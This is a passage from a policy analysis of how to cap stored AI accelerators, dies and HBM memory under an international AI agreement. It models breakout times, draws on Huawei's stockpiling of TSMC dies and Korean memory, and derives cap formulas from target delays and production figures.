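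Much smaller stocks matter if the dangerous amount of training is lower. The draft would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At the slower rate, 100,000 H100s would pass that limit in seven hours, and 1,000, which would fit in a single truck, would pass it in a month. Scher and colleagues set the limit partly to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they don't claim that a run just above it would produce superintelligence.

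A withdrawing state would probably restart its factories as well and add the new accelerators to the run. At 40 per cent of rated speed, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations needs about 480,000 accelerator-months, where one accelerator-month is one H100 working for a month. The stock contributes S of these every month from the start. After the delay D, the factories add P accelerators each month, and every one of them then keeps working. The run ends at the month t for which

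S × t + P × (t − D)² ÷ 2 = 480,000.

(The second term counts only once t is larger than D.) With the same illustrative output and delay as before, the results are:

| H100s in storage | Months to finish, lines running | Months to finish, lines idle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 14.1 |
| 50,000 | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| 100,000 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 200,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

If production lines are idle, a stock of 100,000 accelerators saves a state more than nine months in completing a run of this size, but only one month in reaching a million accelerators. The saving is larger for the run because the stored accelerators can work on it while the lines restart, and 100,000 of them nearly half finish it in two months. If the lines are already running, the stock saves no more than a month on either measure. A cap on stored accelerators therefore gains far more time in an agreement that has stopped production than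 in one that only limits it.

The model favors the withdrawing state in some ways. It assumes that new accelerators join the run as soon as they leave the factory, that thousands of them can work together without extra losses, and that the state already has the data, software and engineers it needs.

### Installing and powering the stock

So far we have assumed that the stored accelerators start work on the day of withdrawal, which isn't possible. They first have to be installed in servers, and the servers in a building with power, cooling and a fast network. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, disclosed in May 2025 that it needed about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it. Epoch AI reports that this had fallen to "within weeks" by late 2025.

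Large stocks take longer to install. Epoch AI records that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025, a little over five months later. Growth across many sites is faster. OpenAI's computing power rose from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million during 2025, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 110,000 a month. At that pace, a state would need nine months to install one million stored accelerators. The stock would then save about a year of the 21-month breakout rather than all of it, since a state without a stock could prepare buildings for new accelerators while its factories restarted.

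Electricity may delay the use of stored chips more than labour does. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that chips sit in warehouses if the grid can't supply them. A whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. At that ratio, 100,000 chips need about 200 megawatts and a million need about 2 gigawatts, which is slightly more than OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

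A state planning to withdraw could prepare to install stored accelerators quickly by building data centres for ordinary computing and leaving space in them, which would not break a cap on chips. The agreement might also create such space if inspectors removed accelerators from existing data centres and left the buildings connected to the grid. The state could then install stored accelerators there within weeks. Negotiators who count installation time as part of the delay would also need to monitor empty buildings with large power connections.

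### What if the state already has millions running?

Installed accelerators need none of this preparation. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 would more than double the total sold. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

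Those shares of the 20 million come to about 14 million H100-equivalents for the United States and about two million for China. If China could use all two million for one training run the size of Grok 4's, the run would take about a week, and another 200,000 from storage would shorten it by less than a day. The United States, using all of its accelerators, would finish in about a day. Neither country could use its full total this way, because the accelerators are spread across many data centres and not all could work together. But a tenth of China's would need only two and a half months. A cap on stored accelerators therefore does very little to delay breakout if the agreement leaves installed ones in working order.

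Scher and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their draft, which keeps existing accelerators in use. They concede that a country might break out quickly, leaving others little time to stop it, and rely on verification and the political will to enforce the agreement. A state that withdraws can send the inspectors home and keep its accelerators running, but other governments would know from the earlier monitoring which buildings to disable. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each building within 12 hours from an international airport. The prospect of losing the accelerators might also deter a state from withdrawing.

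The value of a cap therefore depends on how many installed accelerators would survive. The next table assumes a state has two million H100-equivalents installed and 200,000 in storage. It shows how long a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take if other governments disabled or destroyed a given share of the installed accelerators but none of the stored ones. It leaves out installation time and new production.

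| Installed accelerators disabled or destroyed | Time without the stock | Time with the stock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 days | 6.6 days |
| 90 per cent | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 99 per cent | 24 months | 2.2 months |
| All | No run possible | 2.4 months |

At 90 per cent, the stock halves the time. At 99 per cent, it cuts a two-year wait to about two months, which makes a cap one of the most valuable parts of the agreement. The same reasoning applies if the parties agree to dismantle most of their installed accelerators. A treaty that destroyed millions of running accelerators but allowed a few hundred thousand to be stored as spares would lose much of its benefit.

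The outcome is less clear if the parties agree only to switch accelerators off. A state that withdraws can switch them on again, and they are more useful to it than anything in a warehouse because they already have buildings and power. They would count as disabled for this purpose only if turning them back on took months. Inspectors might be able to ensure that by removing essential parts and keeping them in another country.

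The installed base is also less separate from stored stock than the objection implies. The gap between Epoch AI's estimates of 20 million H100-equivalents sold and 12 to 16 million running is four to eight million, which are somewhere between the chip designer and a working data centre. That range is inferred from assumed delays of three to six months, and nobody has counted the accelerators. But if an agreement suddenly banned new installations, they would be left uninstalled, and the parties would begin with a finished stock many times larger than the 200,000 in these examples.

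The size of China's installed base is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's total. Other governments could disable only the accelerators they could find. If just 200,000 smuggled ones kept running in unknown places, China could finish the run in 2.4 months even if its declared warehouses were empty. The problem is probably smaller in the United States, where ownership is much more concentrated. Five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

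## What did Huawei's stored dies and memory show in practice?

Huawei made much of its AI hardware in 2024 and 2025 from stored foreign parts. It had obtained millions of logic dies from TSMC through intermediaries and stocked up on South Korean memory before US export controls stopped legal sales at the end of 2024. No other case comes as close to showing how much a stockpile helps a country that loses its suppliers. However, China's own factories kept running, including those of SMIC, its leading contract chipmaker, which produced logic dies throughout. The case can therefore show how long stored parts last and which one runs out first, but not how long idle factories take to restart.

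### How the dies reached Huawei

US restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the wider controls of 2022 and 2023 were meant to do the same to every Chinese designer of advanced AI chips. Huawei got round the restrictions by having other companies place its orders. In 2024 it bought roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. The wafers held dies for the Ascend 910B, an accelerator with a single logic die. Huawei can also put two of these dies in one package to make the more powerful 910C.

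The route came to light in October 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them, had found a TSMC die in one of Huawei's accelerators. Earlier reports had named SMIC as the manufacturer. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* argued that Huawei couldn't have passed off such a complex design as an intermediary's own. However, an unnamed Taiwanese official later acknowledged that the chips had ended up with Huawei, according to CSIS.

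A year later TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and again found TSMC dies, along with an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). At least some of Huawei's best accelerators still depended on foreign parts.

A teardown can show who made one chip, but not how many others exist. The figure of 2.9 million dies comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which cites its own data. CSIS, citing unnamed government officials, gives "more than 2 million". The two figures are compatible, since the second is a minimum, but outsiders can't check either.

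TSMC faces a possible fine of $1 billion, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. The United States has since introduced a rule requiring chip factories to investigate their customers, but the dies were already in China by then.

### Buying memory before the deadline

The US government announced its controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million HBM stacks, 7 million of them in the month between those dates. Including other suppliers and routes, they estimate a total of 13 million.

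Chinese companies had much more than a month's warning. CSIS says the plan leaked to Bloomberg in August 2024, while IFP puts the leak nearly six months before the rule. That August, The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* cited a source who said they had been buying since early in the year, before the leak. China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of 2024. CSIS criticises the US government for losing the element of surprise while it debated the rule.

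Even so, more than half of the 13 million stacks arrived in the last month. A 910C takes eight stacks, so 7 million would supply 875,000 of them before packaging losses, more than all the accelerators Huawei made in 2025. HBM takes more than six months to produce, so Samsung can't have started making that memory after the announcement. The stacks must have been in storage or well along the production line, which is why a month was enough time to deliver so many. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung had failed to break into the supply chain for Western accelerators and sold to Chinese customers instead.

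Chinese companies also hoarded manufacturing equipment. Japan and the Netherlands often match US controls six months late or not at all, and Patel and colleagues report that Chinese firms use the gap to place rush orders for years' worth of machines. The memory manufacturer CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected US sanctions that never came. Two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, bought more than they could use, following a strategy that a source described to CSIS as "buy everything you can, while you can." They completed a sale of surplus machines to SMIC in early 2025.

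Negotiating an agreement on chip stocks would probably take months or years, so companies would have at least as much warning as they had before the US export controls. But hoarding would be less useful under a cap on stocks. The US rule stopped new sales but let China keep everything it had already bought. A cap would apply to all 13 million memory stacks, regardless of when they arrived, and China would have to give up the excess. A state expecting a cap would instead have a reason to hide parts or, if the cap exempted installed accelerators, to build the parts into accelerators and install them.

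### How many accelerators could the parts make?

Each 910C needs two logic dies. Tom's Hardware lists four HBM stacks for the single-die Ascend 910, which implies eight for the 910C. Epoch AI's figures of 128 gigabytes of memory per 910C and 16 per stack also imply eight. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging.

Huawei had to share the memory with other Chinese firms, including Baidu. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent, or about 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei, but nobody has published a count. The table converts each estimate into 910Cs.

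| Stored part | Amount | 910Cs before packaging losses | 910Cs at 75 per cent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies, as estimated by Patel and colleagues | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.1 million |
| TSMC dies, minimum given by CSIS | 2 million | 1 million | 750,000 |
| HBM, all of China | 13 million stacks | 1.6 million | 1.2 million |
| HBM, Huawei's assumed share | 10.4 million stacks | 1.3 million | 980,000 |

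Huawei's stockpiles of dies and memory were close to balanced. At four stacks per die, 2.9 million dies need 11.6 million stacks, slightly more than Huawei's assumed share. Memory then became much scarcer than dies, because SMIC kept making dies while China made very little HBM.

Huawei's output in those years suggests the same. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 accelerators in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and put 2025 at 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The two-year total exceeds 1.1 million because a 910B uses only one die. If all the accelerators other than those 653,000 were 910Bs, the total contains about 2 million dies and 7.9 million stacks. If a quarter of the parts were lost in packaging, Huawei would have used about 2.6 million dies and 10.5 million stacks. By this rough arithmetic, the memory ran out around the end of 2025 with some dies still in storage, even without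 counting the dies SMIC had made.

Patel and colleagues also expected China's foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. They calculate that with enough memory Huawei could have made 1,175,000 accelerators that year, 370,000 more than their estimate of its actual output. Epoch AI estimates that enough HBM was left at the start of 2026 for 280,000 more 910Cs. It starts from the same 13 million stacks, so it isn't an independent check on that number. Its remainder is higher because it subtracts only the accelerators made since late 2024 and assumes that 80 per cent survive packaging.

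The finished accelerators were also less useful than their number suggests. The AI developer DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60 per cent of an H100's performance when running models, according to CSIS. By that measure, 1.1 million of them equal about 650,000 H100s. DeepSeek also couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. A withdrawing state with a similar stock might have to solve the same software problems before attempting a large training run.

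### How much time did the dies save?

The importance of Huawei's stored dies depends on how quickly SMIC could have made the same number. In early 2025, CSIS reported that SMIC was processing about 20,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre line. Each wafer had room for about 80 Ascend dies, of which about 16 worked fully. If SMIC had used the whole line for Ascend dies, it would have produced 320,000 good dies a month and needed nine months to match the 2.9 million from TSMC. But SMIC also made phone processors and other chips on that line. If it had used a quarter of the line for Ascend dies, matching TSMC's total would have taken three years.

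The stored TSMC dies saved Huawei less time as SMIC expanded. SMIC aimed to process 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, partly with the machines from SiEn and Pensun. At that rate, and with the yield still at 20 per cent, the full line could have replaced the TSMC dies in under four months. The *Financial Times* reported that 40 per cent of SMIC's dies worked, which would have cut the time to under two months, but industry sources told CSIS that the figure was still 20 per cent.

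The stored dies helped most when SMIC was weakest. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without these dies. A state that withdrew from the agreement could use stored dies in the same way while its factories recovered.

Huawei produced an estimated 54,000 910Cs a month in 2025. At that pace, it would need 20 months to use up 2.9 million dies. Huawei was short of memory and working to commercial orders, so it could perhaps have gone faster, and its experience doesn't show how quickly a government in a hurry could assemble accelerators. Still, the parts saved Huawei time over years and never gave it a million accelerators at once.

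### Did the stock run out in 2026?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that the TSMC dies would run out within nine months. They also predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million accelerators in 2026 unless it obtained more foreign HBM. They expected CXMT to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

No public source confirms whether or when the dies ran out. Huawei's projections for 2026 still included dies in inventory, according to Bloomberg's sources, whose account IEEE ComSoc reproduces. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that customers had bought every 910C available. This could be because Huawei had run out of stored parts or because demand was strong.

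Huawei's total output seems to have risen. Epoch AI estimated 1.5 million accelerators for 2026 by adding up the memory available for each model.

| Model | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably a slower Chinese-made memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM left from the 2024 stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
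| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

On these figures, HBM limited Huawei's output, as Patel and colleagues had expected. Chinese-made HBM supplied only 240,000 accelerators, close to their forecast. The 910Cs, which used the old stock, still made up nearly two-fifths of Huawei's computing output more than a year after the controls took effect. Subtracting the other models from Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents leaves about 340,000 for the 910Cs.

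The forecast was wrong about whether Huawei would substitute slower memory. Half of Huawei's estimated output is the 950PR, the slower-memory version of the Ascend 950. Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory unsuitable for leading AI models and large-scale use. An estimate of how much time a stock saves can be wrong for the same reason if it assumes that the state will keep building the same chip.

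SMIC makes the 950PR's logic dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Each is about 400 square millimetres, down from about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because SMIC's process leaves more defects, and a small die is less likely to contain one. Huawei had therefore changed both the memory and the logic to suit what Chinese factories could make.

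Analysts disagree about how many dies those factories can supply. According to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, JP Morgan expected Chinese producers to make 800,000 to 850,000 large dies in 2026. SemiAnalysis thought SMIC could make over 5 million in the last quarter alone if it gave half its output to Ascend. After packaging losses, JP Morgan's figure would be enough for only about 300,000 910Cs, roughly as many as CXMT's memory was expected to supply. If JP Morgan's estimate is right, TSMC's dies were nearly as valuable to Huawei as the foreign HBM.

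The figures for Chinese-made HBM may be too high. In late 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's newest stacks worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. Nobody had confirmed any production at XMC, a smaller firm that Epoch AI also counts as a supplier.

Tom's Hardware also disagrees with Epoch AI about the 950PR, reporting that a card built on it carries 112 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei calls the memory its own HBM and doesn't disclose who makes it. If it were ordinary HBM, 750,000 units would need about 3.5 million stacks of 24 gigabytes each, well above the 2 million forecast for CXMT. A slower memory therefore seems more likely, though a teardown would settle the question.

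Prices suggest that the shortage continued. The 910C cost about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 and more than 110,000 by September, according to *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (CNews, 2026), a Russian report that draws on Reuters and attributes rising prices across Chinese AI chips to scarce HBM. In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one newer-generation unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year.

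Smugglers reportedly bring in this memory attached to nearly worthless processors, because US rules judge a package by its processor. Workshops in mainland China then melt the solder and lift the memory off, breaking many of the stacks. TechRadar, quoted by Stan, criticizes the account for relying on anonymous dealers and giving no quantities. Epoch AI estimates the amount from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. A price of $4,000 for a 24-gigabyte stack is about eleven times higher than that assumption. If the distributors' prices have risen by a similar factor, the same revenue represents far less memory.

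## What should count towards the cap, and how high should it be?

Huawei held most of its reserve as logic dies and HBM stacks, so a cap on finished accelerators alone would have missed nearly all of it. Counting every stored part would include these, but it would also include the large numbers of half-made and unsold chips that a working chip industry always has. A useful cap has to be low enough to delay a state that withdraws and high enough to allow whatever production the agreement still permits, and in some cases no number meets both conditions.

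### Finished accelerators that aren't running

A state that withdraws from the agreement can seize any accelerator on its territory, so its cap should count all finished stock held there, including stock that foreign companies own.

This matters most for chips in transit, which can wait for months. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that under the US export rule of January 2026, an H200 bound for China must first pass a test at a laboratory in the United States, where the government also collects a 25 per cent tariff. The chip then needs Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, citing two unnamed people, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If the cap excluded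 chips in transit, these would not count towards any country's total, though Beijing could let them in at any time. They would add substantially to China's own production. CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in all of 2026, so the chips in Hong Kong equal roughly a year and a half of that output, or about eight months of it on Epoch AI's higher estimate for Huawei. A chip at sea could count towards the exporter's total until the importer confirms receiving it.

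Accelerators already mounted in servers should also count towards the cap. If it covered only loose accelerators, a state could avoid it by building them into servers, which also brings them closer to use. Nvidia's largest customers needed about a month to bring its new Vera Rubin systems into production, half as long as the previous generation took, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). An accelerator should stop counting towards the cap only once it is running in a declared and monitored data centre.

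Spares are physically identical to other finished stock, so if they were exempt, a state could label its whole reserve as spares. It is safer to count them and set the cap high enough to allow a reasonable number.

### Stored parts and rejects

Sawing is the only step between a finished wafer and cut dies. If the cap counted only cut dies, a state would leave its dies on the wafer until it withdrew from the agreement, and then cut and package them within a couple of months.

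Counting wafers requires an estimate of how many dies on each one work. Reports from CSIS and the *Financial Times* conflict on whether an SMIC wafer yields 16 or 32 working Ascend dies out of 80, so a store of 10,000 wafers could count as 160,000 dies or 320,000. Factory test results would narrow the range, but the parties would still need a default estimate for untested wafers.

Excluding high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would exempt the part that takes longest to make. Counting only finished stacks would leave a smaller gap, because a state could keep memory dies loose and stack them after withdrawing from the agreement. According to IFP, eight-layer and twelve-layer stacks of the same generation use the same dies, so loose dies could go into either. The simplest rule would count every eight loose dies as one stack.

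If rejected parts didn't count towards the cap, an owner could keep usable dies and memory outside it by classing them as rejects. Chipmakers often disable the faulty sections of a die and use the rest. If an SMIC wafer has 16 fully working dies, the other 64 are rejects. If a quarter of those still ran at reduced speed, the rejects would contain as many usable dies as the counted stock. Failed accelerators may also hold good memory. A workshop might be able to remove the eight HBM stacks from each 910C that didn't survive packaging. Counting rejects until someone destroys them, as Scher and colleagues propose for broken accelerators, closes this gap. The parties could count partly working dies at a lower rate, but the tests to set that rate would probably cost more than destroying the dies.

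Only work in process has a good case for partial exclusion, since a factory can't run without it. A complete exemption would let a state hide a die bank by stopping wafers a few steps short of completion. A better rule would exempt only what normal production requires, which is the permitted monthly output multiplied by the months a chip spends on the line. States would then have a reason to exaggerate their production times, because at 100,000 accelerators a month, each extra month claimed would exempt another 100,000.

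### Pieces, H100-equivalents and potential accelerators

A cap on the number of accelerators is simple to count, but it allows more computing power as chips improve. Suppose the parties set a cap of 300,000 accelerators when the standard chip is the H100. IFP's figures imply that a B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so 300,000 B200s would equal about 680,000 H100s. Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia's 2026 output works out to an average of 3.9 H100-equivalents per chip. At that rate, 300,000 accelerators would equal nearly 1.2 million H100s, even if the cap was intended to keep a state well below one million. Manufacturers could also reduce the count by putting more dies in each package, as Huawei did when it combined two 910B dies in the 910C.

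Separate limits for each model have a similar weakness, because each additional model adds its own allowance. The US export rule caps shipments of each type of chip to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. CNAS estimates that this would allow up to 850,000 H200s, or nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents with AMD's MI325X included. If the US government licensed every model eligible under the rule, the total would be 2.3 million.

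The rule also shows the difficulty of basing a limit on sales. IFP estimates that it would permit about 787,500 H200s. CNAS's estimate is higher, mainly because CNAS assumes that American buyers took 85 per cent of H200s, while IFP assumes 75 per cent. Nvidia doesn't publish the actual share. A treaty that set a fixed number would avoid this dispute.

A cap set in H100-equivalents allows the same total computing power even as chips get faster, but it relies on their rated speed. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100, whereas DeepSeek reportedly found that it delivered about 0.6 of an H100's performance when running models. The rated figure is still the better basis for a treaty, because actual performance changes as software improves and the state whose chips are being counted would have an incentive to report low performance.

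Rental prices suggest that old chips should not count for less each year, though governments that hold them might argue for this. IFP found that the median on-demand price for an hour on an H200 rose from about $3.20 at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, even as sales of new H200s collapsed. Buyers preferred newer chips, but existing H200s were still worth running.

Neither unit provides a way to count dies or memory stacks, so negotiators need a third measure, potential accelerators. This is the number of finished accelerators in storage plus the number that could be made from the stored parts. To convert the total into H100-equivalents, negotiators also need to decide which accelerator to assume the parts would go into. The memory for 100,000 H200s could instead go into 75,000 B200s, which together have the computing power of about 170,000 H200s. The cautious choice is to assume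 the most powerful chip whose dies the state can obtain, so the count for the same memory would rise when a better chip came out.

### Separate caps or one combined cap

The parties could set separate limits for finished accelerators, dies and HBM, or a single limit on potential accelerators. With a single limit, they would also have to specify whether to count dies or memory when a state holds more of one than the other. The table compares these rules for three invented holdings, with every limit set at 100,000 accelerators or the parts for 100,000.

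| Holding | Three separate caps | One cap, counting the scarcer part | One cap, counting the more plentiful part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 finished, dies and HBM for 40,000 more | Within all three | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 finished, dies and HBM for 100,000 more | Within all three | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| None finished, dies for 500,000, no HBM | Over the cap on dies | 0 | 500,000 |

Separate caps on finished AI chips, dies and memory let a state end up with twice the intended number of chips, because it can fill all three caps and then assemble the dies and memory into more chips. A combined cap prevents this because finished chips and parts count towards the same limit.

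Counting the scarcer part most accurately measures what a state could build by itself on the day it withdraws. But it would allow unlimited dies as long as the state had no memory, and the state could turn them all into accelerators after a single delivery of HBM. This is a realistic risk for countries that supply each other. If Taiwan held dies for 500,000 accelerators and South Korea held the memory for them, both would have a count of zero.

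Counting the more plentiful part avoids that result but overstates what each country can make. Taiwan and South Korea would each be counted as having 500,000, a million in total, when their combined parts could make only half that. The best solution is probably to count the more plentiful part and let close suppliers declare their stocks jointly, so the two would be counted as having 500,000 between them. Deciding which countries may declare jointly would be politically difficult, particularly for Taiwan.

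### Calculating the cap from a target time

Once the parties agree on a unit, they can work backwards from the breakout time they want. As before, Q is the number of accelerators that a withdrawing state wants, P its monthly output and D the delay before new ones arrive. If the state must need at least T months to reach Q, its stock S can be at most

Q − P × (T − D).

With the earlier illustrative values (a million accelerators, 100,000 a month and an 11-month delay for idle factories), an 18-month target allows

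1,000,000 − 100,000 × 7 = 300,000.

The formula applies only if T is at least as long as D. If T is shorter, any stock below Q passes the test, because the state can't add to its stock before the deadline.

The result is very sensitive to the delay, and there is little evidence about how long the delay would be. If production takes five months, the lower estimate given earlier, instead of eight, the delay falls from 11 months to eight.

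| Target breakout time | Cap with an 11-month delay | Cap with an 8-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 900,000 | 600,000 |
| 15 months | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| 18 months | 300,000 | 0 |
| 21 months | 0 | Target out of reach |

For each month that the estimate of the delay is off, the cap will be off by a month's output. If negotiators set the cap at 300,000 and the delay turned out to be eight months, the state would reach a million accelerators in 15 months instead of 18.

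With production lines running, the delay is zero. A 12-month target would then require an impossible stock of minus 200,000, because the factories would make a million accelerators in ten months even if the warehouses were empty. To meet the target, the parties would have to reduce production capacity to about 83,000 a month with no stock, or to about 67,000 a month with a stock of 200,000. Slowing the factories wouldn't be enough if they could speed up again, because P is the rate at which they could produce after withdrawal.

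The formula therefore gives a state with more factories a lower cap, although its industry would ask for a higher one. Any installed accelerators that the state could still use after withdrawing must also be subtracted from the cap. Under the 300,000 limit, a state that could keep 200,000 running could store only 100,000 more.

A million accelerators is also only one possible endpoint. If the parties want to delay a training run of a given size, the stock has to be much smaller, because stored accelerators can work on the run while the factories restart. During that time the cap is simply the accelerator-months that the run needs, divided by the months of delay wanted. On the earlier assumption that H100s run at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the caps for a six-month delay would be:

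| What the agreement is meant to delay by six months | Largest stock, in H100s |
|---|---|
| A state having one million accelerators | Just under 1,000,000 |
| A training run the size of Grok 4's | 80,000 |
| The smallest training run that the draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit | 160 |

The last figure is about twenty servers. A stock of 300,000, acceptable under the 18-month target above, could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under seven weeks. The choice of endpoint matters far more than any of the factory figures, and it depends on judging which AI systems are dangerous. Since nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, the lower caps are easier to defend on safety grounds, provided the agreement also deals with installed accelerators.

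### The minimum that ordinary production needs

A cap also has a practical minimum. By Little's law, the average number of items in a production line equals the rate at which they leave it multiplied by the average time each one spends there. A supply chain that delivers 100,000 accelerators a month and takes five months to make each one therefore has parts for 500,000 in process on average, or for 800,000 if each one takes eight months. Both numbers are above the 300,000 cap.

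A cap is still possible while factories are running, because work in process shouldn't count towards S in that case. The formula already counts chips on the line at withdrawal as the ones that the factories deliver over the following months, so adding them to the stock would count them twice.

The finished accelerators do have to fit under the cap. Suppose each spends a month with the manufacturer and another month waiting for installation, so that two months' output is always in storage. For a 12-month target, that stock plus 12 months of production must total no more than one million accelerators. Production capacity could then be at most about 71,000 accelerators a month, with 143,000 in storage. If capacity were higher, any cap that left room for the industry's normal stock would be too high to meet the target.

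If an agreement halts production, factories no longer need work in process, and any wafers left on the line become a serious loophole. If the wafers survived the pause, which isn't certain, a state that restarted its factories would get finished accelerators after three months instead of 11. It could reach a million accelerators in 13 months with no finished stock, eight months sooner than if the lines had been empty. The agreement should therefore require factories to finish or destroy everything on the line. If production takes eight months, finishing the wafers would add about 800,000 accelerators to the stock just as the cap took effect.

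Spares are the other unavoidable stock, and the number needed depends on how often accelerators fail. Chip companies seldom publish failure rates, but their warranty costs give a rough indication. Nvidia (2026) reported using $589 million of its warranty provision in six months, in its quarterly filing for July, about 1.3 per cent of what its products cost to make in the same period. This percentage differs from the failure rate because it covers everything Nvidia sells, excludes failures after the warranty ends, and includes some repairs that cost much less than a new chip. For illustration, suppose that 2 to 5 per cent of accelerators fail each year.

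| Accelerators installed | Replacements needed each year |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 20,000 to 50,000 |
| 2 million, roughly China's share in H100-equivalents | 40,000 to 100,000 |
| 14 million, roughly the United States' share | 280,000 to 700,000 |

If factories can deliver a replacement in eight months, a state needs to store about two-thirds of the replacements it needs in a year. For one million installed accelerators, that is between 13,000 and 33,000, well below most of the caps above. If the agreement closes the factories, the spares have to last until the agreement ends. Ten years of replacements for one million accelerators would come to between 200,000 and 500,000, which could exceed the 300,000 cap. The United States could use up the same allowance in about a year.

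The parties could avoid this by allowing a small supply of new accelerators, released only in exchange for broken ones that inspectors had collected, much as Iran received its reactor fuel in small batches. They could instead let computing capacity shrink as accelerators failed. Storing ten years of spares would be the worst choice, because it would create the reserve that the cap is meant to prevent.

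### What companies hold in normal trading

Nvidia's accounts suggest how much stock a large chip company keeps without any plan to stockpile. Its inventory was $10.1 billion in January 2025 and $19.8 billion that October, according to a summary by Game Industry Library (2025). By July 2026, Nvidia reported $31.6 billion, more than triple the figure 18 months earlier. It was divided as follows.

| Nvidia's inventory | 25 January 2026 | 26 July 2026 |
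|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Total | $21.4 billion | $31.6 billion |

Finished goods fell by 22 per cent in those six months while the total rose by 48 per cent, so the stock would have appeared to be shrinking under a cap that counted only finished accelerators.

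The July total equals about 3.9 months of production costs at that quarter's rate. Three months earlier, Nvidia (2026) reported inventory of $25.8 billion, or 3.8 months. The company seems to hold a fairly steady amount relative to its output, as Little's law would predict. Its work in process covers only 1.7 months of costs, well below the five months that a chip spends in production. Suppliers probably own the chips for much of that time, and the accounts value a half-finished chip at only part of its final cost. An agreement would also need figures from suppliers and server builders.

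Memory may become a larger part of the stock. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion in July 2026 to $390 billion in October, mostly because of multi-year memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware. If an agreement halted packaging but memory makers kept delivering under those contracts, stocks of unused HBM would grow.

Book value would be a poor substitute for counting chips. In spring 2025, a new US export rule took effect with no grace period, leaving Nvidia unable to sell its H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The company wrote down $4.5 billion of inventory, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). The chips themselves were unchanged, but under a cap on inventory value they would have counted for almost nothing.

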